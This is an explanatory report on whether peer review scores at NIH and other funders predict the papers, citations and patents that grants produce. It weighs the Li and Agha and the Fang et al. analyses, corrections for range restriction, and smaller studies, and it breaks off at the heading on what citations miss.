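# Does peer review of research proposals predict which research will succeed?

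## How do funders choose research, and what would it mean for them to choose well?

In peer review of research proposals, experts judge scientific work before it is done. A funder collects a batch of proposals, a panel of scientists ranks them, and the funder pays for the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. Some years later, the funded projects have produced papers, patents, a new treatment or very little, and anyone with access to the records can compare the results with the ranking. If the panel judged well, the projects it ranked higher should generally have better results.

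It is hard to establish whether funders choose well. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) concluded that nobody had yet properly tested whether review scores at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, predict which research will succeed. Both worked in the NIH office that runs most of the reviews. Most of the evidence from before and since also comes from NIH, so this report describes its procedure in some detail.

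### One application at NIH

NIH consists of institutes and centers, each with its own subject and budget. Its most common research grant, the R01, supports one defined project for up to five years. According to the Center for Scientific Review's *Answers for Applicants for NIH Funding* (2022), NIH assigns an application to an institute that might fund the work and to a panel called a study section. The study section judges the application's scientific merit but has no money to award.

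At least three panel members read the application closely and write critiques. They score the importance of the research and the rigor of its methods. Since January 2025, NIH has asked them to judge the applicant's expertise and resources only as sufficient or not. Each also gives an overall impact score from 1 (best) to 9. NIH's *Scoring Guidance* (2013) labels a 1 "exceptional", a 5 "good" and a 9 "poor". Reviewers weigh the separate criteria as they see fit, so the overall score is not a simple average of the criterion scores. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, defines impact as the likelihood that the project will have a powerful influence on its field. By that definition an impact score is a forecast, so it seems fair to check how accurate it is.

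Panels don't have time to discuss every application. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the panel discusses roughly the half with the best preliminary scores from their assigned reviewers. This sorting is called triage. The rest get written critiques but no final score.

If the neuroscientist's application reaches discussion, the assigned reviewers present it and the other members question them. According to *First-Level Peer Review*, an archived guide for NIH applicants, a discussion usually lasts 10 to 15 minutes, and the other members skim the application during that time. Then everyone votes, including members who weren't assigned to read it. They score privately, in whole numbers, but they can see the assigned reviewers' scores.

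*Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2025) reports that NIH cancelled more than 370 review meetings during that autumn's government shutdown, involving 11,000 reviewers and 24,000 applications, or about 30 reviewers and 65 applications per meeting. With three reviewers assigned to each application, roughly nine in ten votes come from people who have skimmed the proposal, heard a short discussion and seen three colleagues' marks. The panel's average therefore combines about 30 opinions that are far from independent.

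NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13. On a panel of 30, one member who votes 5 instead of 2 moves the final score by one point on a scale from 10 to 90.

Some panels mark more generously than others, so for R01s and some other grants, NIH converts the score into a percentile, which is the share of the panel's applications that scored as well or better. At the 5th percentile, only 5% of applications did so. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from NIH's neurological disorders institute (NINDS), describes the comparison group as the applications that the same panel reviewed over its last three meetings.

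The application then goes to the institute, where program officers, the staff who recommend awards, weigh the score, percentile and critiques against the institute's priorities and draft a funding plan. An advisory council, made up mainly of outside scientists, must recommend an application before the institute can fund it. NIAID's *Second-Level Review* states that the council looks for obstacles, such as unresolved concerns about human subjects, and does not repeat the scientific review. NIH staff explained in a podcast that councils generally approve most applications as a group and discuss only a small number. The institute's director makes the final decision.

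The panel only advises on funding, but historically the final decisions have closely followed its advice. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. Panels discussed 48% of them and NIH funded 17.4%. NIH funded about 95% of the applications in the best ten percentiles, compared with 57% of those between the 15th and 20th. Around 15% of the awards went to applications that a strict ranking by score would have left out.

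### The triage NIH has used since the 2025 shutdown

In November 2025, NIH changed how panels choose which applications to discuss, to clear the backlog of cancelled meetings. Panel members now vote to sort the applications into thirds. They discuss the top 30 to 35%, label the middle third "competitive but not discussed" and label the rest "not competitive and not discussed". At 10 to 15 minutes each, discussing half of 65 applications would take between five and eight hours, while discussing a third would take no more than about five and a half. This fits Reed's expectation that nearly all meetings could finish within a day.

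The emergency arrangement has continued past the end of the backlog. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps it for the January 2027 council round, citing record numbers of applications. More than 35,000 were already under review in September, before the small-business deadlines, while the previous record for a whole round was 33,640.

Under NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026), an application in the middle third has three written critiques but no overall score, and program staff can still recommend it for funding. Anyone who later checks the panels' forecasts will therefore have no final forecast for awards from this group.

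Money has become scarcer at the same time. DrugMonkey (2026), a scientist who served on one of these panels, reports in the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that the overall success rate was about 13% in fiscal 2025, down from about 20%, and attributes much of the fall to NIH's multi-year funding scheme. DrugMonkey also reports that NIH went from funding virtually every proposal at about the 9th percentile or better to doing so only at about the 4th or better. Small differences between very good proposals therefore matter more than they used to.

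NIH has told its institutes to stop relying on funding lines, the fixed cut-offs above which a proposal would normally be funded. In August 2026 it also proposed to withhold final scores and percentiles from applicants and its own program staff, and to report only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". NIH argued in part that scores distinguish imperfectly between proposals. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) replied that scores may fail to separate two proposals ranked next to each other and still reflect a real difference between the top and bottom of a group. Both could be right, and it would take data to determine how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be meaningful.

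### How two other funders do it

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research in the United States outside medicine, gives its program officers more discretion. They pick the reviewers, who may work separately by correspondence, meet as a panel, or both. Reviewers judge intellectual merit and "broader impacts" (benefits to society). According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, the agency then considers the reviews along with other factors, such as the chance of a transformational result or the mix of approaches in the portfolio. After the shutdown and deep staff cuts, a staff memorandum of 1 December (NSF 2025) further weakened the link between reviews and funding decisions. It lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two, let an NSF employee supply one of the two in rare cases, and allowed program officers to recommend an award without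 any panel discussion.

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, instead ties its awards closely to the ranking. The ERC's *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026) describes a two-step competition judged by 28 panels. Each panel first reads a short statement of the idea with the applicant's CV and keeps up to 44 proposals. It then reads those proposals in full, considers outside referees' opinions and interviews each applicant for about half an hour. The ERC funds the successful proposals in rank order until it has spent the budget.

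The ERC has also published a check on its own triage. Reviewers there mark projects from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Leptin (2025), in *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures*, reports an analysis of 23,459 proposals from 2021 to 2024. Only 34 proposals with no mark above 3.5 reached the second step, and none of those won a grant. Leptin, the ERC's president, took this as grounds for excusing panels from discussing such proposals, and one mark above 3.5 was enough to guarantee a discussion. (For the 2027 calls each panel sets its own threshold.)

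This is a sensible way to save time, but it is weak evidence of good judgement, because the reviewers who gave the low marks belonged to the panels that then turned the proposals down. The analysis shows that panels seldom change their minds, but it can't show what researchers would have discovered through the rejected projects.

### What "choosing well" could mean

To test whether funders choose well, a study needs an *outcome measure*, a definition of what counts as success. The choice of measure can reverse which grant looks more successful. If one grant yields ten papers with 40 citations in total and another yields two papers with 400 in total, the first does better on papers and the second on citations. Neither count is quite what NIH asks its reviewers to predict, and Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite papers because they help make a case, whatever their quality.

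*Correlation* is the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.1 between scores and citations would mean that scores account for 1% of the variation in citations. Lower NIH scores are better, so NIH scores that successfully predict citations have a negative correlation with them.

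*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts the outcome it is meant to forecast. For comparison, Lindner and Nakamura cite a screening test for trainee pilots whose scores correlated at 0.64 with finishing the course, which accounts for about 41% of the variation. That study included trainees across the whole range of scores, but funders can normally follow up only the proposals they fund, and this by itself weakens a correlation.

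When the outcome is simply success or failure, researchers often report the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.0. If two successful projects were at the 3rd and 12th percentiles and two failures were at the 8th and 20th, the success would have the better (lower) percentile in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUC would be 0.75.

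*Reliability* is the extent to which different reviewers, or different panels, give the same proposal the same score. If two panels each pick 20 proposals from the same 100, perfectly reliable panels would pick the same 20, while panels choosing at random would share about four. Reliability also limits predictive validity. In the standard theory of testing, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so if two panels' scores correlate at 0.25, neither panel's scores can be expected to correlate with later success at more than 0.5. But high reliability does not ensure high validity, because reviewers who all favoured famous universities would agree closely and could still be wrong about the science.

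### Predicting, adding information and causing

Even a solid correlation between review scores and research results leaves many questions unanswered. People on both sides of the argument about peer review tend to treat three separate questions as one, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose the better-scored half of funded grants produce an average of 12 papers each and the worse-scored half produce 8. Then scores predict success, at least as measured in papers.

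Now suppose that, regardless of score, applicants with long publication records produce 14 papers and those with short records produce 6. If three quarters of the better-scored half have long records, but only a quarter of the worse-scored half do, the two halves average exactly 12 and 8 papers. The scores still predict output, but they add nothing to what the applicants' track records already show. A funder could make the same forecast from a publication database, without convening 30 scientists. To find out whether the panel learned anything predictive from the proposals themselves, a study has to compare applicants with similar records.

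Whether a grant helps its recipient is a separate question from whether reviewers can predict success. Suppose that applicants just above the funding line go on to publish 8 papers, and that applicants just below it find support elsewhere and publish 7. The grant then added about one paper, however well or badly the panel predicted the totals. Scores could also be close to noise while the money makes an enormous difference to whoever gets it.

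A legislature setting a research budget mostly needs to know what effects the money has. A funder deciding whether to keep, simplify or replace its review panels needs to know what they add to information it could get more cheaply. It can't learn that from a study that shows only that better-scored grants did better.

AI systems now propose experiments and whole research directions, and the people responsible for these systems have to judge the proposals before there are any results, as a funding panel does. Experts have judged other scientists' proposals this way for many years, and there are records of how well they did. Those records are some of the best evidence available on how far to trust that kind of oversight.

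## Do better-scored grants produce more papers, citations and patents?

Across thousands of NIH grants, those with better scores produced more papers, citations and patents on average, even when the applicants had similar records. But scores don't predict well how any single grant will turn out. Much of the dispute over whether peer review works comes from researchers emphasizing one of these facts over the other, as two teams have done with the same data.

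### The largest study

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that acknowledged NIH support or cited the papers. They left out rejected applications to avoid confusing the effect of funding with the panel's ability to predict success.

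Citations varied widely between grants. The median grant's papers received 116 citations, but the mean was 291 because a few grants' papers were cited far more than the rest. The standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean, was 574 citations. The percentiles had a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of about 10 points.

Li and Agha fitted a Poisson regression, a model for counts in which each extra percentile point multiplies the expected number by the same factor:

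expected citations = exp(β × percentile + controls)

With no controls, β was −0.0203, so a score one point worse was associated with about 2% fewer citations. A score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse was associated with exp(−0.0203 × 10.17) ≈ 0.81 times as many citations, or 18.6% fewer.

They then added controls in five steps, keeping the earlier ones each time. The table shows the drop associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

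| Model | Controls added | Fewer citations | Fewer papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | Panel, year and NIH institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | Applicant's recent papers, citations and highly cited papers | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 | Degrees and years since the last one | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| 5 | Earlier NIH grants | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 6 | Institution's rank, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

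Model 2 compares only grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year. The relationship with papers shrinks by about 40%, so much of it reflected fields and periods in which scientists publish more. The relationship with citations persists. Model 3 adds the applicant's publication record, which reduces the remaining relationship with citations by roughly a quarter. A funder could have predicted that quarter from a publication database. The estimates barely change in Models 4 to 6. They should have shrunk further if reviewers had mainly been rewarding experience, skill at writing applications or a famous university.

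Li and Agha call the remainder peer review's "value-added", a term from the economics of education. A teacher's value-added is how much better or worse pupils do than their earlier marks and backgrounds would predict, so a teacher gets no credit for marks that strong pupils would have earned anyway. Likewise, a panel gets credit only for predicting differences that the applicants' records don't. The invented panel in the previous section would have a value-added of zero, because its scores only reflected who had applied.

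The value-added may come from what reviewers know about the applicant rather than from the proposal itself. They may know that an applicant runs a careful laboratory or has promising unpublished results, which no regression on publication counts can capture. One check in the paper's supplement makes reputation a less likely explanation. Among applicants who had never led an NIH grant, a score one percentile point worse was associated with 1.43% fewer citations, almost the same as the 1.46% among those who had. The relationship was also about as strong for people within ten years of their last degree, who have had less time to become well known.

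Scores predicted the most successful papers better than they predicted ordinary output. With all the controls, grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 16% fewer in the top 5%. They also produced 14% fewer patents.

Most of this ability was concentrated among the best-scored applications. Grants near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers each than grants near the 10th percentile, a gap as large as the average number of such papers per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was 0.0004. The 1% or so of awards beyond the 50th percentile did better than their scores suggested. Panels showed no comparable ability to avoid little-cited work, since better-scored grants also produced slightly more papers in the less-cited half of the literature.

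In *What does peer review know?*, a review of this literature, Clancy thinks a doubling is not very impressive. A proposal at the 10th percentile is close to the average funded one, and if reviewers were really accurate, Clancy would have expected the proposals they gave top marks to be perhaps ten times as likely as the average to produce such a paper.

### The same grants, the opposite headline

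The magazine The Scientist reported these results in 2015 under the headline *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*. It quoted the economist Pierre Azoulay, who took them to mean that NIH was doing "a pretty good job". A year later it published an article headlined *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success*.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) used Li and Agha's data but kept only the 102,740 grants scored at the 20th percentile or better. The full dataset includes grants scored worse than the 40th percentile, which would stand no chance of funding today. Funders already know they will reject applications like those, so their hard choices are among the good ones.

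Within this group, each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer papers. The r² was 0.0078, so percentiles accounted for less than 1% of the variation in output. A random forest, a machine-learning method that doesn't assume a straight-line relationship, accounted for only 0.98%. Fang and colleagues also tested how well percentiles separated grants above the median number of citations from those below it. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 334 (17%) had no citations.

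These numbers are compatible with Li and Agha's. At 9.6 citations per point, the 17 points between the 3rd and the 20th percentile are worth about 163 citations. Compared with the average grant's 291 citations, that is a lot. But the standard deviation among grants with the same percentile is about 605, so 163 is only 27% of it. If citations followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen grant at the 3rd percentile would beat one at the 20th about 58% of the time. (They don't, so this is only a rough guide.)

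Now suppose a funder chooses between 100 grants at the 3rd percentile and 100 at the 20th. The expected gap grows a hundredfold, to about 16,300 citations, but the standard deviation of the difference between the two groups is only about 8,600, because the luck of individual projects partly cancels out. The better-scored group should then receive more citations more than nine times in ten. So a programme can benefit considerably from scores that would be nearly useless for predicting which of two particular grants will do better.

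The same arithmetic applies to the dispute between NIH and the Society for Neuroscience over how far apart two scores must be for the difference to mean something. When two grants score five points apart, the chance that the better-scored one does better is about 52%, rather than 50%. Five points is roughly the distance between the 4th and 9th percentiles, where NIH's effective cut-off has recently moved. The slope may be steeper at that end of the scale, but it would have to be many times steeper for the better-scored of two such applications to be a safe choice.

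An AUC based on the median treats a grant with 130 citations and one with 10,000 as equal successes, so it is hardly affected by the very highly cited papers, where Li and Agha found the scores most useful. The 17% figure shows that a perfect percentile does not guarantee success, but Fang and colleagues don't give the share of uncited grants at other percentiles, so we can't tell from it whether the best-scored grants failed less often. Some of the 334 may not have failed, because the count covers only papers that acknowledged the grant within five years, and scientists sometimes forget to acknowledge their funder.

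Clancy suspects that the teams' results also differ because Fang and colleagues modelled raw citation counts, while Li and Agha modelled proportional changes. He prefers the proportional approach because a few very highly cited grants dominate the results when raw counts are used. He adds that the scores don't look very informative in either analysis.

Fang and colleagues say that even the weak relationship they found may partly reflect when the grants were awarded. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH's funding lines got stricter, so recent grants would tend to have both better percentiles and more citations, regardless of how well the panels predicted success. Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for the year of award. Li and Agha did, in Model 2, and the relationship with citations got slightly stronger.

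### Do the scores stop working after the 2nd percentile?

Fang and colleagues conclude that panels cannot tell stronger proposals from weaker ones between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where most funding decisions fall. Other writers have repeated this. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, for example, describes the range from 2% to 20% as having "essentially no signal".

Fang and colleagues grouped the grants by whole percentile and tested for differences in citations between the groups. Groups at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than all the worse-scored groups. From the 3rd percentile on, neighbouring groups did not differ significantly.

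That test had little chance of finding a difference. If the grants were spread evenly, there would be about 5,000 per percentile point. With a standard deviation of 605, chance alone would make the difference between two such groups' averages vary by about 12 citations (605 × √(2/5,000)), and the difference to be detected is 9.6. A test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about one time in eight, and less often after any correction for making many comparisons. Finding no reliable difference between neighbouring points therefore doesn't rule out a difference between the two ends of the range.

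Comparing the ends of the range is a much more powerful test. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, the gap between the 3rd and 20th percentiles would be 163 citations, more than 13 times the margin of 12 that chance produces. But that slope comes from a line fitted to all the grants from 0 to 20, including the top few points, where the relationship is steepest. The slope from 3 to 20 is probably lower, and Fang and colleagues don't report it separately. Even if it were half as steep, the gap would be about 82 citations, nearly seven times the chance margin.

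If the true slope between percentiles 3 and 15 were zero, the top three groups (percentiles 0, 1 and 2) would have to account for the whole relationship. Their grants would need to average about 300 more citations than the rest, or roughly double. Li and Agha's results suggest that the slope isn't zero. Their smoothed curve, which lets the slope vary along the scale, keeps falling all the way to the 50th percentile. Among grants at the 15th percentile or better, each one-point worsening in percentile was associated with 2.9% fewer citations, compared with 1.6% in the full sample. This subset includes the top few percentiles, so the result doesn't settle what happens from 3 to 15, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that scores stop predicting citations among good applications.

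Between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, panels probably tell better applications from worse ones, but so weakly that the order of any two nearby applications is close to arbitrary. This claim is narrower than the one people repeat, but it is still a serious criticism of a system that funds one of those applications and rejects the other. Fang and colleagues used it to argue for a lottery within the top 20%.

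### Smaller studies

Before Li and Agha, several studies within NIH had found no link between percentile scores and output. According to Fang and colleagues, an analysis of just over 400 renewal grants at the general medical sciences institute found no correlation between percentile and papers. Danthi and colleagues (2014) found no correlation between percentile and either papers or citations in 1,492 grants from the heart, lung and blood institute. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) describes this result as no monotonic association with any citation measure, meaning that citations did not steadily rise or fall as percentiles got worse.

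The r² of 0.0078 in the larger dataset is a correlation of about −0.09. If the true relationship is that weak, a study needs around 1,000 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and one with 400 would miss it more often than not. Danthi and colleagues had enough grants that they should usually have found it. If the correlation were half as large, they would have missed it about 60% of the time.

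The relationship between scores and output may have been weaker at the heart institute than across NIH as a whole. The first study's method could also have hidden a relationship. In a follow-up from the same group, *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that the first study had used raw citation counts, without adjusting for field, type of article or year, and had not accounted for what the investigators published before the grant.

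In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), Lauer and colleagues examined a much larger sample than in their earlier work, 6,873 new cardiovascular grants from 1980 to 2011. They counted "top-10%" articles, those cited more often than 90% of articles of the same type, topic and year. The grants produced 62,468 articles, of which 22% made the top 10%, more than twice the share expected of articles in general. This could reflect good selection, the funding or both. This time, grants with better percentiles did tend to produce more top-10% articles, but the association was modest and the AUC was only 0.52.

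Lauer and colleagues then found that better-scored grants also had larger budgets. When they measured output as top-10% articles per million dollars, the association with percentile disappeared. Li and Agha instead added the size of the award to Model 6 and found that the coefficient on percentile did not change. These results are compatible because the two calculations measure different things. Suppose a $2 million grant produces four top articles and a $1 million grant produces two. Both produce the same number per dollar, so a funder trying to buy as many top articles as possible should be indifferent between them. But whether the panel identified the better project depends on what the second team would have done with $2 million. If it would have produced only three articles, the panel was right to prefer the first project, even though the two grants produced the same number of articles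 per dollar.

A study from outside NIH, *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014), seems at first to show a far stronger relationship. It used the records of 2,063 applications to a biomedical funder that Gallo and colleagues could not name for contractual reasons. The funder supported 227 of them between 1999 and 2006, with grants similar to R01s. A panel of about ten people scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. Most of the reviewers were new each year, and applicants could not resubmit. Gallo and colleagues reported that scores explained 44% of the variation in projects' citations, adjusted for the age of the papers (R² = 0.44).

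That figure, though, is the correlation between scores and group averages. They put projects with identical scores together, which gave 21 groups of between 1 and 30 projects. Averaging removes most of the luck that makes individual projects hard to predict. In the NIH data, if the relationship is a straight line, averaging the roughly 5,000 grants at each percentile would raise the r² from 0.0078 to about 0.98, without making a panel any better at predicting a single grant.

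Gallo and colleagues also compared the better-scored and worse-scored halves of the funded projects. The better-scored half had significantly more citations (p = 0.008). That difference corresponds to about 3% of the variation between individual projects, which is stronger than the NIH result but of the same order, and the sample is small. The comparison also leaves out one project that had a very good score of 1.3 and far more citations than any other. Gallo and colleagues removed it as an outlier so that it wouldn't create a false trend. This was statistically cautious, but a funder who wants breakthroughs cares most about such projects, and in this programme 30% of the projects earned 89% of the citations. Projects as successful as the one removed are too rare for a sample of 227 grants to show whether panels can spot them.

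Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, reviewed 105 papers for Canada's health research funder. They concluded that peer review is "at best only a weak predictor of future performance", and classed this as a finding on which several well-conducted studies agree. Their conclusion fits all the results above, but they base it partly on a count of studies: six found no association between rankings and later citations or papers, and two found a weak one. Such a count can mislead because, if the true correlation is around −0.09, many studies with a few hundred grants will report no association even though a small one exists. All the correlations in this section except the most recent also come from funded grants alone, with no correction for the missing rejected applications, which tends to make the correlations smaller.

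### Results from other countries

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In Hungary, Győrffy, Herman and Szabó (2020), in *Research funding*, found that applicants' past performance predicted their later output better than reviewers' scores did. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022), a study of British research, summarises the Hungarian result as slightly more output from better-scored grants. Neither finding conflicts with Li and Agha's, because a publication record can be the stronger predictor while the panel's scores still improve the prediction.

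The most informative recent test uses data from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) covers 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018 and 16,636 individual evaluations of them, each linked to the reviewer who wrote it. NIH studies have generally had only the panel's combined verdict. The Danish study followed the funded projects for at least five years and measured papers, citations, citations relative to the field, and attention outside academia. It also applied a statistical correction because rejected proposals have no results to measure.

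Overall, the scores predicted success poorly on every measure. Franzoni and colleagues then used a language model to compare each proposal's text with the reviewer's earlier publications, treating a close match as a sign of expertise in the topic. Scores strongly predicted later success on all four measures when the reviewer had close expertise, but not when the reviewer had average or little expertise.

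Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on which proposals won, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' scores did.

The foundation did not assign reviewers at random, so part of the specialists' advantage could come from the proposals they were given. Proposals on mainstream topics are more likely to get a specialist reviewer, and their outcomes may also be easier to predict. Franzoni and colleagues reduced this problem by allowing for differences between individual reviewers, but they accept that they could not remove it.

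If their result holds at NIH, it may help explain why panel scores there are such weak predictors. Most of the votes in a panel's average come from members who only skimmed the application, and many of them probably work on other topics. But they see the assigned reviewers' scores, so it's hard to guess how much information the averaging loses, and none of these studies tested it.

Franzoni and colleagues also measured the size of each reviewer's errors by comparing where a score placed a project among the others with where the project ended up. Specialists made larger errors than other reviewers. This can be true even if specialists' higher scores went with better results, because a reviewer can put projects in the right order and still misjudge how well each will do. For example, if a reviewer expects three projects to finish at the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles of success, and they finish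 at the 30th, 40th and 50th, the order is right but each estimate is 40 percentile points too high.

The specialists were generally right about the proposals they scored lowest, but badly wrong about many of those they scored highest. A preference for novel, riskier research did not seem to explain these errors. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may overrate the importance of their own field, look for confirmation of what they already believe, or deliberately promote work close to their own, but they did not test these explanations.

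## Why is a score hard to test when only the winners are funded?

Almost all the NIH correlations come from grants that NIH chose to fund, and nobody knows what the other applicants would have done with the money. Lindner and Nakamura argue that such correlations can't show whether peer review works, whatever the result. In their data, NIH funded 17.4% of applications, and 97% of the awards went to applications at the 30th percentile or better.

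Lindner and Nakamura object that funded grants cover too narrow a range of scores, that staff hand-pick the grants funded outside that range, that projects change after review, and that citations are a poor measure of value. They worked in NIH's review office, so they had a reason to discount unfavourable results, but their objections apply equally to favourable ones.

### How a narrow range hides a good test

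Scores on one pilot-selection test correlated at 0.64 with finishing the course, but among the top 13% of candidates the correlation fell to 0.18. When everyone in a group has a similar score, differences in score can't explain much of who passes, while luck, health and instructors vary as much as before. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, reports that during the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces put 1,036 men through pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. Psychologists then recalculated the correlations between test scores and success in training using only the 136 men who would have met the entry standards in force at the end of the war. Among these men, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.03 for a test of mechanical principles and from 0.40 to −0.03 for a test of coordination, so anyone with data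 on only the 136 would have concluded that both tests were useless.

Range restriction explains only part of the fall from 0.64 to 0.18. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 13% have a standard deviation about 0.43 times that of the full group, and the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.34. Thorndike called the results for the smaller group "somewhat unstable", and with 136 men, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction. The men also had to pass a separate qualifying examination. In addition, the formula doesn't strictly apply when the outcome is pass or fail.

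### Correcting the NIH correlation

The statistician Karl Pearson worked out in 1903 how to reverse the effect. Let r be the correlation in the selected group, and let U be the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation in the selected group. The correlation among all candidates is then

R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

The r² of 0.0078 that Fang and colleagues found makes r about 0.088, ignoring the minus sign. Their grants were all at the 20th percentile or better, and the standard deviation of their percentiles was about 5.6. A percentile is a rank, so the percentiles of all applications would spread evenly from 0 to 100, which gives a standard deviation of about 29. (This is partly hypothetical, because panels never give a final score to about half of the applications.) U is therefore 29/5.6, or about 5.2, and

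R = 0.088 × 5.2 / √(1 − 0.0077 + 0.0077 × 27) ≈ 0.42

On this calculation, scores that account for less than 1% of the variation in citations among good applications would account for about 17% among all applications.

The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, so that each additional percentile point goes with the same drop in citations anywhere on the scale, and that the scatter around that line is equal throughout. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, review what happens when these assumptions fail. For example, the correction can overshoot if the slope is steeper at the extremes of the scale than in the middle. At NIH the slope is steepest among the very best scores.

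The straight line can't be right. The average funded grant had 291 citations and was at about the 14th percentile. If citations fell by 9.6 for every percentile point after that, they would reach zero at around the 45th percentile, and more than half of all applications would have negative expected citations. The table shows how much the answer depends on what replaces the straight line. All three versions are consistent with the 0.088 among good applications.

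| Assumption about citations beyond the 20th percentile | Correlation among all applications |
| --- | --- |
| They keep falling by 9.6 per point, with equal scatter | 0.42 |
| They keep falling by about 3% per point, and the scatter shrinks in proportion | 0.28 |
| They stop falling, with equal scatter | 0.05 |

The last row looks unlikely, because citations among funded grants keep falling as rank worsens, at least to the 50th percentile. But NIH funds few grants ranked that low, and staff choose them individually. To find out which row is closest to the truth, a funder would have to support ordinary proposals from the bottom half of the ranking and track their results.

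Correction also magnifies chance errors, which hardly matters with over 100,000 grants but does in the smaller studies. Danthi and colleagues found no correlation among their funded heart, lung and blood grants, but they could easily have missed a correlation of 0.05. With the same U, that corresponds to about 0.25 among all applications, so their result is compatible with panels that rank the full range of applications fairly well.

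Even if the figure of 0.4 were secure, it should do little to reassure a panel choosing between applications near the funding line, because it would describe how well reviewers sort all applications, including the many that nobody would consider funding. For choices among good applications, the uncorrected 0.088 is still the relevant number.

Range restriction can also mislead researchers who compare two predictors. Dunbar and Linn give an example in which one measure correlates at 0.50 with later performance and another at 0.45. If an organisation admits only the top 10% on the first measure, the correlations among those it admits fall to 0.23 and 0.31, so the better predictor now looks worse. Review scores are like the first measure, because funders select on them directly. This could partly explain why applicants' past performance predicted output better than reviewers' scores did in Hungary.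 A funder that dropped its panels because publication records were the better predictor among its own grantees might be making this mistake.

### Exceptions and revisions

NIH does fund some applications with poor scores, but Lindner and Nakamura point out that these are unlikely to be typical of poorly scored applications. Institutes funded one in six applications between the 25th and 30th percentiles, one in 16 between the 30th and 35th, and fewer than one in 32 between the 35th and 40th. If staff pick the most promising ones, these grants will do better than poorly scored applications would in general, and the scores will look less useful than they are.

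Even slight skill among the staff could produce a large distortion. Suppose that, among applications between the 30th and 35th percentiles, the staff's own judgement correlates at only 0.2 with later citations. The top sixteenth of a bell curve averages 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard deviation of citations is still about 605, the applications that staff choose would average about 240 more citations than the whole group (0.2 × 1.97 × 605). At 9.6 citations per point, that equals 25 percentile points. A grant at the 33rd percentile would then do about as well as a typical one at the 8th.

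Lindner and Nakamura don't show that staff choose this well, or even better than chance. The distortion should also be smaller among the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, because institutes turn down far fewer applications in that range. They still turned down 43% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles, however.

The third objection is that the project scientists carry out differs from the one the panel scored. After the review, staff negotiate with applicants, who may supply missing information, fix a weak design or drop an experiment, but the score stays the same. Lindner and Nakamura found that across 6,830 awards, NIH gave applicants less money and less time than they had requested. Applications with worse scores had larger cuts, and their awards took longer to arrive.

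They read this as a sign that poorly scored projects changed and improved the most before they began, which would make scores look less accurate. Fang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts, because a team that gets less money, and gets it late, may well publish less, which would make scores look more accurate. Both effects are plausible, but we can't tell which is larger from Lindner and Nakamura's figures, which record budgets, durations and delays but not whether the science got better.

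If projects do improve, the correlation between scores and outcomes doesn't measure all of a panel's value. When a reviewer spots a flaw in time for the applicant to fix it, the review has helped the project, but the fix also makes the reviewer's low score a wrong prediction.

### What citations miss

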